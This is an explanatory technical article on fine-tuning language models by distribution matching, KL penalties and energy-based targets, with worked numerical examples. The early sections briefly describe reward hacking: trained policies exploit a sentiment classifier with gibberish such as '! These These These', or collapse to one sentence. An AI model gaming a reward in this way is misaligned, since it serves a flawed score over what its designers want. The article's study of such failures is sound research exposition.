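# Fitting language models to a target distribution with forward KL

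## Two ways to change what a language model says

Distribution matching is a method of fine-tuning language models, which means training them further after they have learned to imitate a large body of text. The designer specifies the probability distribution that the outputs should follow, and training moves the model's distribution towards it. Most work on alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its designers want, instead uses a function to score each output and trains the model to raise the average score. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) calls this method reward maximization. It includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) calls the dominant approach. Reward maximization and distribution matching are more closely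 related than they appear.

### What a language model computes

A language model takes a prompt x and gives every possible output y a probability. An output is a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model computes only the probability of the next token given all the earlier ones, and the probability of a whole output is the product of these:

a(y|x) = a(y₁|x) · a(y₂|x, y₁) · … · a(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

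If the model gives "very" a probability of 0.2 after some prompt, and "good" a probability of 0.3 after "very", then its output begins with "very good" 6% of the time. The letter a stands for the base model, which is the model before alignment.

*Global Autoregressive Models for Data-Efficient Sequence Learning* (Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman, 2019) explains why models of this form, called autoregressive models, are convenient. The probabilities of whole outputs sum to one automatically, because each factor is already normalized. The log-probability of a text is a sum of one term per token, which makes training on examples easy. Sampling is exact, and works by drawing one token at a time and appending it before drawing the next. The drawback is what Parshakova and colleagues call myopia. A model built from next-token decisions has trouble with properties of the whole text, such as repetition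 or consistency over a long distance. Many of the properties people want from fine-tuning are global in this way, such as whether a reply is polite or whether a program compiles.

### Training on a reward

Suppose a function r(x, y) gives each finished output a number. Reward maximization starts from a copy of the base model, called the policy and written π(y|x), and adjusts its parameters θ to raise the expected reward, which is the average of r over the policy's own samples. The simplest algorithm for this, REINFORCE, rests on an identity:

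∇_θ E_{y∼π}[r(x, y)] = E_{y∼π}[r(x, y) · ∇_θ log π(y|x)]

This identity follows from writing the expectation as a sum over outputs and replacing ∇π by π·∇ log π. We can estimate the right-hand side by sampling outputs and computing their rewards. The update then shifts the parameters in the direction that makes each sampled output more probable, in proportion to its reward, so an output with reward 2 gets twice the weight of an output with reward 1. The reward function need not be differentiable, so a classifier, a compiler or a human judge can provide the reward.

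The identity does not refer to the base model, so nothing in it keeps the policy close to that model. If a single output has the highest reward, the optimal policy gives that output probability 1 and everything else probability 0. Korbak calls this distribution collapse and distinguishes it from reward hacking, in which training exploits errors in the reward. Collapse would occur even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the search were exhaustive, since any probability on a second-best output reduces the average reward.

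In practice, the two faults often occur together. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model to continue passages of fiction, using a classifier of positive sentiment as the reward. When nothing kept the policy near the base model, its continuations of unrelated passages all started with "! These These These sound flowed instantly". The classifier rated this gibberish 99.97% positive. Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more outputs, changed the gibberish slightly but did not eliminate it.

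Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) report a cleaner case of collapse in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*. They wanted very positive text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Training with REINFORCE and a classifier as the reward led to phrases such as "highest quality performance performance performance". They then changed the reward to the base model's own probability for the text multiplied by the classifier's output, so that incoherent text scored close to zero. The policy now produced the same sentence in all 10,000 samples, a fluent and friendly message thanking readers for supporting community journalism. A better classifier would not have helped, because there was nothing wrong with the sentence itself.

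Korbak argues that the full distribution is useful even in translation or summarization, where a user may want only the best output. It carries information about uncertainty, and the single most probable output is often poor, so procedures that compare many samples can improve on it. This argument is convincing for systems that draw several samples per prompt, but less so when a system draws one sample and the task has one right answer.

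### The usual remedy

The standard repair keeps the reward and adds a charge for moving away from the base model. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, used it on recurrent networks that generated melodies and text codes for molecules. Their reward for melodies encoded some rules of music theory, which nobody would mistake for a full account of good music, and the pretrained network had to supply the rest. Ziegler and colleagues applied the same idea to GPT-2, replacing the reward r by

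R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / a(y|x))

An output that has become 100 times as probable under the policy as under the base model thus loses β·ln 100, or about 4.6β. Averaged over the policy's samples, the subtracted term is β times a KL divergence (defined below), hence the name KL penalty. The penalty discourages collapse and keeps the policy among the kinds of text on which the reward model, a network, was trained to predict human choices. In these experiments, the labellers judged style, and the penalty was also there to keep the text coherent. After training on 5,000 human comparisons, the tuned model produced continuations that labellers preferred to the base model's 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description.

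The penalty works, but it gives imprecise control over how far the model moves from the base model. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds could end at quite different distances, and for some experiments they adjusted β during training to hit a chosen distance. The penalty also doesn't guarantee variety. When Khalifa and colleagues ran this method with their classifier for very positive sentiment, two sentences made up about 80% of 10,000 samples. This result comes from one classifier, in a comparison run by the inventors of a rival method, so it shows only that such a collapse can happen.

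With this formula, the designer also never writes down the distribution they are asking for. The reward and the value of β determine that distribution, and maximizing the penalized reward amounts to minimizing a reverse KL divergence to it.

### Writing the target down first

Some goals cannot be expressed as a reward for individual texts. Khalifa and colleagues had a version of GPT-2 that wrote Wikipedia-style biographies, only about 7% of which were about women. Raising that share to half is a goal about the proportion, which no single biography can meet or miss. A reward for biographies of women would push the share to 100% if training fully maximized it.

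Distribution matching deals with this in two steps. The first is to define a target p(y|x), a distribution over outputs with the desired properties. The second is to train the policy π until it is close to p. Korbak compares this split to the one between modelling and inference in probabilistic programming, where one first states one's beliefs and then computes with them. Separating the steps helps diagnose a final model that misbehaves, because one can check whether the target was wrong or the policy has not reached it.

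"Close" needs a measure, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It takes two distributions and averages the logarithm of their ratio. The average runs over one of the two, so there are two versions:

KL(p‖π) = Σ_y p(y|x) log(p(y|x) / π(y|x))

KL(π‖p) = Σ_y π(y|x) log(π(y|x) / p(y|x))

Both are zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, but they are not equal. Reduce the biographies to two outcomes, a woman's or somebody else's. Let the target give each a probability of 0.5, and let the policy give women 0.1 and everyone else 0.9. With natural logarithms,

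KL(p‖π) = 0.5·ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.9) ≈ 0.80 − 0.29 = 0.51

KL(π‖p) = 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) ≈ −0.16 + 0.53 = 0.37

The gap widens as the policy gets worse. If the policy never wrote about women, KL(p‖π) would be infinite, while KL(π‖p) would only reach ln 2, about 0.69. The classic version of distribution matching minimizes KL(p‖π), the forward KL.

### Scores without samples

A target is usually easy to state up to a constant and hard to state exactly. Take another task from Khalifa and colleagues: every output must contain the word "amazing", which occurs in about one in a thousand of GPT-2's samples. Let b(x, y) be 1 if the word is there and 0 if not, and multiply:

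P(y|x) = a(y|x) · b(x, y)

This P is an energy-based model: a rule that gives each whole output a non-negative score, without any requirement that the scores sum to one. (The name comes from physics, where one writes the score as e^{−E} and calls E the energy.) To turn the scores into probabilities, divide by their sum:

p(y|x) = P(y|x) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y P(y|x)

The sum Z is the partition function. In the example, it is the share of base-model outputs that pass the filter, 0.001. Each text containing "amazing" therefore becomes 1,000 times as probable as before, and every other text becomes impossible. The relative probabilities of the passing texts don't change, so the target keeps the base model's fluency and variety among these texts.

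Scoring a finished text under P is easy, since we only multiply its next-token probabilities and check whether it contains the word. We can also easily compute how much more probable one text is than another under p, because Z cancels from the ratio. Computing a text's actual probability under p requires Z, which is a sum over all possible outputs. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10¹¹³ outputs of 24 tokens, too many to add up one by one. We can estimate Z from samples, as the example suggests.

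Even an exact value of Z would not provide samples from p. An autoregressive model generates text using a probability for each next token, but an energy-based model scores only finished texts. Choosing the first token correctly would require summing P, for each candidate token, over all the outputs that begin with it. This is the same intractable sum, split by first token. In the example, the base model's next-token probabilities do not account for the chance that "amazing" will appear forty words later.

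One can sample from p indirectly by drawing from another distribution, the proposal q, and discarding or reweighting samples according to P/q. With the base model as the proposal, the "amazing" filter discards 999 of every 1,000 draws. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods, which alter a text step by step, approach p in the limit, but Khalifa and colleagues note that they can be extremely slow and that it is hard to tell when they have converged. The second step of distribution matching therefore does the extra computation once, during training, and produces an ordinary autoregressive policy that generates text at the usual speed.

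### Where the approach came from

Researchers fitted models to distributions built from a reward before the method was used in alignment. In *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016) worked on speech recognition and translation, where each training input has a reference answer. Their target distribution gave higher probability to outputs that were fewer edits away from the reference. They trained on samples from that target as ordinary data, and observed that maximizing reward with an entropy bonus minimizes the KL divergence between the model and the target in the opposite direction. Their target contained no base model. It was also easy to sample from, because they could approximately count the sentences at a given edit distance from a reference, so the difficulty described above hardly arose.

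Parshakova and colleagues wanted to learn from little data. They trained a small network on binary strings of 30 digits that contained a fixed motif, then multiplied its probabilities by a factor that depended on features of the whole string, such as the presence of the motif. The resulting energy-based model, P, fitted the data better than the network alone. To get a usable generator, they drew samples from P by rejection sampling and trained a new network on them. This works only if one can bound the ratio of P to the proposal distribution and rejection sampling does not take too long.

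Later the same year Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, removed the need for samples from p. Their algorithm, distributional policy gradient (DPG), resembles REINFORCE but uses an importance weight, P/q, in place of the reward. They described this as moving from reinforcement learning as optimization to reinforcement learning as sampling. With 500 training strings, the final policy produced the motif about 280 times as often as the initial network, averaged over several motifs and seeds, and its cross-entropy on test strings was 24% lower. With 20,000 strings the initial network was already good, and the advantage disappeared. They used toy data so that the right answer could be computed. They also concede that no policy can fit some targets. A cryptographic filter, for example, may be easy to check on a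 finished string but give no usable guidance on the next digit.

In both of these papers the target came from data. Khalifa and colleagues applied a modified version of the algorithm to GPT-2. Their target, p, was instead the distribution closest to the base model that satisfies conditions a designer imposes on the outputs.

### Notation

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| a(y\|x) | Base model | The model before alignment |
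| π(y\|x) | Policy | The model under training |
| P(y\|x) | Energy-based model | A non-negative score for each whole output |
| Z | Partition function | The sum of P over all outputs |
| p(y\|x) | Target | The normalized distribution P/Z |
| q | Proposal | The distribution that supplies the samples |

Notation varies between papers and can be misleading. Jaques and colleagues write p for the pretrained network and q for the policy, while Norouzi and colleagues write p for the model and q for the target.

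The phrase "forward KL" is even more confusing, because it gives a direction without specifying the two distributions. Khalifa and colleagues use it both for KL(p‖a), the distance from target to base model, which they minimize when they choose the target, and for KL(p‖π), the distance from target to policy, which measures how well training has gone. Their "reverse KL" is KL(π‖a), which does not involve the target, whereas Korbak and colleagues use the term for the distance from policy to target. From here on, forward KL means KL(p‖π) and reverse KL means KL(π‖p). The KL penalty, β·KL(π‖a), always compares the policy with the base model.

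## Building the target from constraints on outputs

Khalifa and colleagues call their way of specifying a target "generation with distributional control". The designer picks measurable features of the outputs and fixes the average value each feature should have. Usually many distributions have these averages, and the target is the one among them that is closest to the base model. For a model that writes without a prompt, x drops out of the formulas.

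### Features and their averages

A feature φᵢ(y) gives each finished output y a number, often 1 for yes and 0 for no. Its expected value is called its moment, which for a yes/no feature is the share of outputs that have it. The designer sets a desired moment μ̄ᵢ for each feature. If φ₁ marks texts about sports and φ₂ marks texts that mention a woman, then μ̄₁ = 1 and μ̄₂ = 0.5 describe a model that writes only about sports and mentions women in half of its texts. The sports condition is a pointwise constraint, because an average of ones and zeros reaches 1 only if every output scores 1. The condition on women is a distributional constraint.

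Features can also take values between 0 and 1. In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) used a classifier that rates how favourably a text treats the people in it. GPT-2's continuations of prompts about Muslims scored 0.385 on average, compared with 0.568 for Christians, so they set the desired moment for Muslims to 0.568. This equalizes only the averages, so the scores could still be spread differently around the mean in the two groups.

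Let C be the set of all distributions with the desired moments. The target is then

p = argmin over c in C of KL(c‖a)

The target should be as close as possible to the base model because the constraints alone permit absurd solutions. For example, a model that alternated between two memorized biographies, one of a woman and one of a man, would have exactly the right share of women. If the base model gave every text the same probability, this rule would reduce to the maximum entropy principle of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, which selects the least specific distribution with the given averages. The rule uses KL(c‖a) rather than KL(a‖c) because the latter is infinite for any c that excludes a text the base model can write. Minimizing KL(a‖c) therefore would not work with pointwise constraints.

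### The form of the solution

Khalifa and colleagues take their central theorem from a 2004 tutorial by Imre Csiszár and Paul Shields. It assumes that there are finitely many outputs, which a cap on length guarantees, that the base model gives each of them some probability, and that at least one distribution meets the constraints. Under these assumptions there is exactly one target p, and it is proportional to

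P(y) = a(y) · 1[y ∈ X_C] · exp(Σᵢ λᵢφᵢ(y))

The middle factor is 1 if at least one distribution in C gives y positive probability, and 0 otherwise. It removes outputs that the constraints rule out. The exponential factor has one real number λᵢ per constraint. A positive λᵢ gives more weight to outputs with a high value of φᵢ, a negative one gives them less, and zero means the constraint has no effect. Distributions of this form are an exponential family.

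If two permitted outputs have the same feature values, the target multiplies their base model probabilities by the same factor, so their relative probabilities don't change.

The theorem also includes a Pythagorean identity, which holds for every c in C:

KL(c‖a) = KL(c‖p) + KL(p‖a)

The name comes from an analogy with geometry, in which p is the foot of the perpendicular from a to C and the divergences are squared lengths. The identity can be proved by subtracting KL(c‖p) from KL(c‖a), which leaves the average of ln(p/a) under c, equal to Σᵢ λᵢμ̄ᵢ − ln Z. This value is the same for every c in C because all members of C have the same moments, and setting c = p shows that it equals KL(p‖a). The identity implies that p is the only minimizer of KL(c‖a) in C, since KL(c‖p) is positive for every other c.

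### A worked example

Take the biography model again, with 7.4% women at the start and a goal of 50%. Let φ be 1 for a biography of a woman. The target multiplies the probability of each such text by e^λ and then normalizes, so λ has to satisfy

0.074·e^λ / (0.074·e^λ + 0.926) = 0.5

This gives e^λ = 0.926/0.074 ≈ 12.5 and λ ≈ 2.53. The denominator is the partition function, Z ≈ 1.85. After division by Z, each biography of a woman is 6.8 times as probable as before, and every other biography is 0.54 times as probable. The distance from the base model is

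KL(p‖a) = 0.5·ln(0.5/0.074) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.926) ≈ 0.96 − 0.31 = 0.65 nats

where a nat is the unit of a divergence computed with natural logarithms.

Any other distribution that reaches 50% women is farther from the base model than p is, and the Pythagorean identity gives the difference. Suppose that a tenth of the base model's biographies of women are about actresses, and that a distribution c reaches 50% with actresses as the only women. Its distance from p is 0.5·ln 10 ≈ 1.15 nats, so its distance from the base model is 1.80 nats. The constraint accounts for 0.65 of this, and the unnecessary restriction to actresses accounts for the rest.

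### Constraints on every output

When all constraints are pointwise, the target reduces to the filtered distribution a(y)·b(y)/Z from the "amazing" example, where b(y) is 1 if y meets every constraint and 0 otherwise, and Z is the filter's acceptance rate. If b(y) = 1, a distribution that always produces y belongs to C, and if b(y) = 0, no distribution in C can produce y, so the middle factor in the theorem is b(y). Every φᵢ equals 1 on the outputs that pass, so the exponential is constant there and cancels in the normalization.

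This target is the base model conditioned on its output passing the constraint. Korbak defends the view that alignment means conditioning a base model on evidence about human preferences, and this target is a literal case of that view.

For every text that passes, ln(p/a) is −ln Z, and therefore

KL(p‖a) = −ln Z

The target's distance from the base model depends only on how rare the passing texts are. GPT-2 uses "US" in about 7 of every 1,000 samples, and requiring the word gives a distance of 5.0 nats. For "amazing", which appears in 1 of every 1,000 samples, the distance is 6.9 nats, and for "amusing", which appears in 6 of every 100,000, it is 9.7 nats.

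The exponential form can only approximate a filter. With P(y) = a(y)·exp(λ·b(y)), a target in which 99% of texts contain "amazing" needs λ ≈ 11.5, one with 99.9% needs 13.8, and 100% would need an infinite λ. The theorem guarantees that such approximations can get arbitrarily close to p. Khalifa and colleagues use them whenever at least one constraint is distributional, because the same code can then handle every case. They cap any λ that grows without limit.

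### Finding λ

With one yes/no feature, we can solve for λ by hand. With several features that overlap, such as gender and profession, there is usually no such formula. Khalifa and colleagues fit the values numerically:

1. Draw N outputs y₁, …, y_N from the base model and compute their features. They used N = 20,000.
2. For a trial value of λ, give each output the importance weight w_j = P(y_j)/a(y_j) = exp(Σᵢ λᵢφᵢ(y_j)).
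3. Estimate the moments that this λ would produce: μ̂(λ) = Σ_j w_j φ(y_j) / Σ_j w_j.
4. Adjust λ by gradient descent to reduce the squared distance between μ̂(λ) and μ̄, and return to step 2.

Step 3 is self-normalized importance sampling. It doesn't require computing Z, because it divides by the sum of the weights, which estimates N·Z. The estimated moments converge to the true moments as N grows. The procedure generates text only once and reuses the samples for every λ. Changing λ changes only the weights, so each adjustment takes little compute.

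In the biography example, about 1,480 of the 20,000 samples would be about women. With λ = 0, all weights are 1 and the estimated share is 7.4%. The share rises to 18% at λ = 1, 37% at λ = 2 and 62% at λ = 3. At λ = 2.53, the 1,480 biographies of women carry as much total weight as the 18,520 others.

*disco*, an open-source library for this kind of control (Kruszewski, Rozen and Dymetman, 2023), uses a different loss in the last step. It minimizes the KL divergence from the target to the distribution that the current λ defines. The gradient is the current moment minus the desired one, so descent raises λ when a feature is too rare and lowers it when the feature is too common. The second derivatives of the loss are the covariances of the features, so the loss is convex in λ and descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

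Khalifa and colleagues stopped fitting λ when the squared error fell below 0.01, which for a single share permits an error of up to 10 percentage points. A fit that starts at 7.4% and rises toward 50% may therefore stop near 40%, at λ ≈ 2.12. The target would then miss the specification before training began, and a trained model that fell short of 50% might still match its target well. A stricter rule would take almost no extra computation, and the sample is precise enough to support one. With 1,480 biographies of women, the standard error of the share is only about 0.7 percentage points.

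Rare features are harder to constrain because few samples contain them. A word like "amusing" would appear about once in 20,000 samples, and one text is little evidence of how the word occurs with other features. Kruszewski and colleagues allow the samples to come from a proposal other than the base model, which helps if that proposal produces the feature more often.

### Why a reward alone cannot ask for half

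Suppose we tried to obtain the 50% share with a reward r(y) for each biography. Let s be the policy's share of women, and let r_w and r_o be the average rewards of its biographies of women and of everyone else. The expected reward is

s·r_w + (1 − s)·r_o

For fixed r_w and r_o, the expected reward is linear in s. The best share is 100% if r_w is larger and 0% if r_o is larger. If the two are equal, every share is equally good. No choice of r therefore makes 50% the unique best share. Korbak and colleagues conclude that reward maximization cannot define such constraints.

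Expected reward alone is linear in the share of biographies about women, so maximizing it pushes that share to an extreme. A KL penalty adds a curved term, and the optimum can then lie in between. With a penalty of strength β, a reward of 2.53·β for every biography of a woman has the target above as its optimum. The number 2.53 does not measure how good a biography is. It depends on the base model's starting share, so the designer has to state the desired share first and then fit the number to it.

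### Several constraints at once

Khalifa and colleagues also set several distributional constraints at once. In one experiment, they asked for 40% of biographies to be about people in science, 40% in art, 10% in sports, and 10% in business and politics. The base model's shares were 1.5%, 10.0%, 19.5% and 10.9%, so meeting the targets meant raising the science and art shares, lowering the sports share, and leaving the business and politics share almost unchanged.

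Hybrid constraints combine the pointwise and distributional kinds. In four further experiments, every biography had to be about someone in one chosen profession, and half had to be about women. The trained models moved towards all of these goals but did not fully reach them. A hybrid target has the form a·b·exp(λφ), where b filters for the profession and φ indicates whether a biography is about a woman. One can build this target in stages because the closest-distribution rule has a transitivity property. Projecting the base model onto the looser set of constraints, and then projecting the result onto the full set, gives the same target as projecting the base model directly onto the full set.

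The distances also add up. Only 1.2% of the base model's biographies were about scientists, so filtering for scientists puts the target −ln 0.012 ≈ 4.42 nats from the base model. If women also made up 7.4% of those scientists, raising their share to half would add 0.65 nats, for a total of 5.07.

When a designer adds a constraint, the λ values already fitted can serve as starting values, but they will not generally remain correct. Khalifa and colleagues write that these values can be reused directly, but an old λ stays valid only if the new constraint leaves the old moment unchanged. Suppose women made up 20% of the base model's scientists. The factor of 12.5 fitted on all biographies would then produce 76% women among scientists, and the correct factor would be 4.

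### One target for each prompt

Most uses of language models involve a prompt, and whether an output is acceptable may depend on it. *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2021) extends the filtered target to this case by giving each prompt x its own target, a(y|x)·b(x, y)/Z(x), where Z(x) is the acceptance rate for that prompt.

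The experiments used four filters, none of which requires a reference answer. A French translation passed if every number word in the English source, such as "two", appeared as a digit. A summary passed if it contained at least four named entities, such as people, places or organizations, and all of them occurred in the source document. A Python function passed if it compiled or, in a separate experiment, if it followed Python's official style guide.

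The acceptance rate Z(x) now varies from prompt to prompt, and so does the target's distance from the base model, −ln Z(x). In the translation task, 0.6% of the base model's outputs passed on average, while about 40% of the generated functions compiled. With a single target, Z is a constant that rescales every training update equally, so adjusting the learning rate can compensate for it. With many prompts, leaving out Z(x) would give a prompt with an acceptance rate of 40% forty times the weight of one at 1%. Korbak and colleagues tested this by replacing the separate values with one running average. The results were clearly worse for summaries but only slightly worse for code, where Z(x) varied less between prompts.

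Some prompts may have no target distribution. If a filter requires a summary to contain four entities that occur in the source, and the document names only three, no summary can pass, so Z(x) = 0 and the target cannot be normalized. The designer has to exclude such prompts or relax the requirement for them.

Korbak and colleagues left distributional constraints on prompted models to later work, and the disco library added support for them. It uses a single λ for all prompts and averages the moment over both prompts and outputs. In their demonstration, Kruszewski and colleagues set a target of 0.8 for a chatbot's average classifier score on each of four personality traits, with the average taken over a list of conversation openers.

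A constraint on the average over prompts can be met even if the outputs differ widely from prompt to prompt. Suppose a model is asked equally often for a biography of an engineer and a biography of a novelist, and the base model writes about a woman 5% of the time for engineers and 40% of the time for novelists. If half of all outputs must be about women, a shared λ multiplies the odds in both cases by about 5.3. In the resulting target, 22% of the engineers and 78% of the novelists are women. To get half in each case, the designer would need a separate constraint, with its own λ, for each type of request.

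### What the designer has to supply

In disco, the designer passes in a list of features and a list of desired averages, and the library builds the energy-based model. The theorem does not determine either list. Khalifa and colleagues cite a finding that 18.58% of biographies on English Wikipedia are about women, compared with 7.4% of those generated by a model trained on such texts. The designer could set the target to match Wikipedia, which requires λ ≈ 1.05 and puts the target 0.07 nats from the original model, or to write about women half of the time, which puts it 0.65 nats away. Choosing between these targets requires a judgement about what the model is for.

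The desired averages also have to be compatible. If no text can count as both about a woman and about a man, then no target distribution can have 70% of texts about women and 40% about men. The fitting procedure might not reveal this, because a result near 65% and 35% has a squared error of about 0.005, which is within the tolerance of 0.01.

Features are often crude proxies for what the designer cares about. Khalifa and colleagues identified texts about women by the proportion of female pronouns, and texts about particular professions by word lists. The science list included "student", and the list for business and politics included "king", "queen" and "communist". When a trained classifier supplies the feature, its mistakes become part of the target.

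The target preserves the base model's patterns that the designer leaves unconstrained, so these omissions matter as much as the constraints. If the base model writes about women mostly as actresses and men mostly as footballers, a target that only requires 50% women keeps both patterns. The hybrid experiments avoided this by fixing one profession per model. To balance women and men within every profession in a single model, the designer would need a feature for each combination, such as "a woman and a scientist", and a desired share for each.

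## The target hidden in reward maximization with a KL penalty

Korbak and colleagues proved that maximizing reward with a KL penalty minimizes the reverse KL to an implicit target. Ziegler and colleagues had mentioned the optimal policy in 2019 without deriving it.

### The equivalence

The quantity to maximize is

J(π) = E_{y∼π}[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖a)

The reward-tilted target multiplies each base model probability by an exponential of the reward:

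p(y|x) = a(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y a(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β)

Its logarithm is log a + r/β − log Z. Substituting this into the reverse KL gives

KL(π‖p) = E_π[log π − log a − r/β] + log Z = KL(π‖a) − E_π[r]/β + log Z = log Z − J(π)/β

and therefore

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖p)

Z does not depend on the policy, so any change to the policy that raises J lowers the reverse KL by a proportional amount. The highest possible J is β·log Z, and only p reaches it. Even if a network cannot represent p exactly, the two objectives rank the policies it can represent in the same order. With many prompts, the identity holds for each prompt separately.

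Unlike an ordinary reward, the penalized reward r − β·log(π/a) depends on the policy's parameters, so differentiating J produces an extra term, −β·E_π[∇log π], besides the REINFORCE term. The extra term is zero because E_π[∇log π] is the gradient of the sum of all the policy's probabilities, which is always 1. Running an ordinary policy gradient algorithm therefore moves the policy towards p and doesn't require knowing what p is.

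With a suitable reward, this target can be any distribution p that gives positive probability to the same outputs as the base model a, because the reward r = β·log(p/a) has p as its optimum. Korbak and colleagues object that the target has a restrictive form and that β has no clear meaning, but the restriction comes from practice. People usually choose a reward that measures quality, tune β by trial, and accept the distribution that results.

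### How β shapes the target

Suppose the base model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Tilting multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^{1/β}. At β = 1 this factor is 2.72, and the share of correct answers in the target is

0.05·2.72 / (0.05·2.72 + 0.95) ≈ 12.5%

A perfectly trained policy would then be wrong seven times out of eight. The share of correct answers reaches 50% at β ≈ 0.34 and 99.9% at β = 0.1, where the factor is about 22,000.

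At β = 1, a policy that is always right has a lower J than the base model. Its reward is 1, but its KL divergence from the base model is at least ln 20 ≈ 3.00 nats, so its J is at most −2.00. The base model has J = 0.05, and the target has J = ln Z ≈ 0.08.

As β goes to 0, the incorrect answers disappear from the target. The correct answers keep their relative probabilities at every β, since they all have the same reward. The limit is therefore the filtered target, a·b/Z, with b = 1 for correct answers. With graded rewards, the limit is the base model restricted to the highest-reward outputs.

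The training signal changes as well. The gradient is

∇J = E_π[(r − β·log(π/a))·∇log π]

and for small β it is almost the gradient of the reward alone, which does not distinguish between policies that are always correct. Let the 5% of correct answers consist of two texts, A with a probability of 4% and B with 1%. The filtered target produces A 80% of the time and B 20%. A policy that only produces A also has a reward of 1, and it is 3.22 nats from the base model instead of 3.00. Its J is lower by only 0.22·β. At β = 0.001 that is about 0.0002, the same loss as a drop in accuracy of 0.02 percentage points. The target at this β is practically identical to the filtered one, but sampling noise can easily swamp the term that holds B at 20%.

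### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula for p as Bayes' theorem in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The base model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood, and p is the posterior, which is the base model updated on the assumption that its output is optimal under the reward. A smaller β makes this evidence stronger. In the example, the likelihood is 2.72 times as high for a correct answer as for an incorrect one at β = 1, and 22,000 times as high at β = 0.1. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a small β as treating the observation as absolute truth and a large β as making only a modest update.

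In variational inference, statisticians approximate a posterior by searching a family of distributions for the one with the smallest reverse KL to it. In these terms, J/β is the evidence lower bound, which cannot exceed log Z. At β = 1, the bound is 0.05 for the base model and rises to 0.08 if training succeeds completely.

This reading justifies the KL penalty as the term that brings in the prior. It also means that rejection sampling from the base model, like fine-tuning, is a way to sample from a posterior.

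Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Maximizing reward without a divergence penalty leads to degenerate text, whereas the method of Khalifa and colleagues minimizes a divergence without reinforcement learning and works well. Korbak and colleagues conclude that the standard recipe succeeds because of the divergence penalty, not the reward maximization.

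Practical experience only partly supports this conclusion. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the policy reaches a chosen distance from the base model. At a given distance, the penalty achieves a higher score from the reward model, but no more of the true reward that the reward model is meant to approximate. Early stopping keeps the policy close to the base model without making p its optimum, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Staying close to the base model may therefore account for much of the benefit, whether or not the policy approximates a posterior.

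Korbak and colleagues also concede that their account does not explain why the average reward grows roughly linearly with the square root of KL(π‖a) in training with human feedback. The tilted targets follow such a law in the simple case where rewards under the base model are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Tilting then raises the average reward by σ²/β and gives a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²) nats from the base model, so the gain is σ·√(2·KL). This may be part of the explanation, but a policy in the middle of training need not match any tilted target.

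### Whether collapse is a fault

The Bayesian argument depends on the assumption that collapse is bad even when the reward is right. Some commenters on a blog version of the paper, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, objected to this assumption. One argued that a model should often converge to a single output, since the best action is not random. Someone who wants ten different attempts at a problem can reward each attempt for succeeding where the earlier ones failed. In this commenter's view, the reward should include variety if it matters, and staying close to the distribution of web text is a crude substitute. Another commenter pointed out that collapse onto the optimal output differs from collapse onto a bad one, and that the case against collapse onto the optimal output was missing.

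The replies gave two reasons for staying close to the base model. The first is that human feedback may never be reliable enough to optimize without limit, in which case the penalty protects against errors in the reward. The second applies to models used to predict the world or to answer questions from human knowledge. With the penalty, feedback selects a conditional distribution from the base model and otherwise leaves the model's knowledge intact. The blog's author accepted that, for a system acting in an environment, the original distribution may have only instrumental value.

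The objection shows that collapse is not wrong in itself. A spread-out target is justified only if we doubt the reward or have a use for several samples.

### Targets that are already narrow

Even someone who wants variety may not get it from the KL penalty. People often blame the loss of variety on reverse KL, which has a reputation for mode-seeking. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the target itself is often concentrated on a few outputs, so that even perfect optimization would produce a narrow policy. Their main tool is the ratio of two outputs' probabilities under the target. Z cancels from it, which leaves

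log(p(y₁)/p(y₂)) = log(a(y₁)/a(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

If the base model gives two outputs the same probability, a reward gap of Δ makes the higher-reward one exp(Δ/β) times as probable in the target. With Δ = 0.1 and β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the factor is about 2.7·10⁴³. With β = 0.1 it is only 2.7. Since β matters only relative to the scale of the rewards, the same β can be harmless for one reward and extreme for another. A learned reward model can easily give two equally good texts rewards that differ by 0.1, and at β = 0.001 that error would practically remove one of them from the target.

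If both outputs have the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays what it was in the base model, so text B stays a quarter as probable as text A whatever the value of β. Equal rewards are usual in mathematics, where every correct answer gets a reward of 1.

When two outputs differ in both reward and base probability, there is one value of β at which they are equally probable. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated policy over 100 tokens. One good token had a reward of 0.75 and a base log-probability of −4.05, while a better but rarer one had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. Dividing the difference in reward by the difference in log-probability gives β = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.132. The trained policy gave more probability to the more common token at β = 0.15 and to the better one at β = 0.10.

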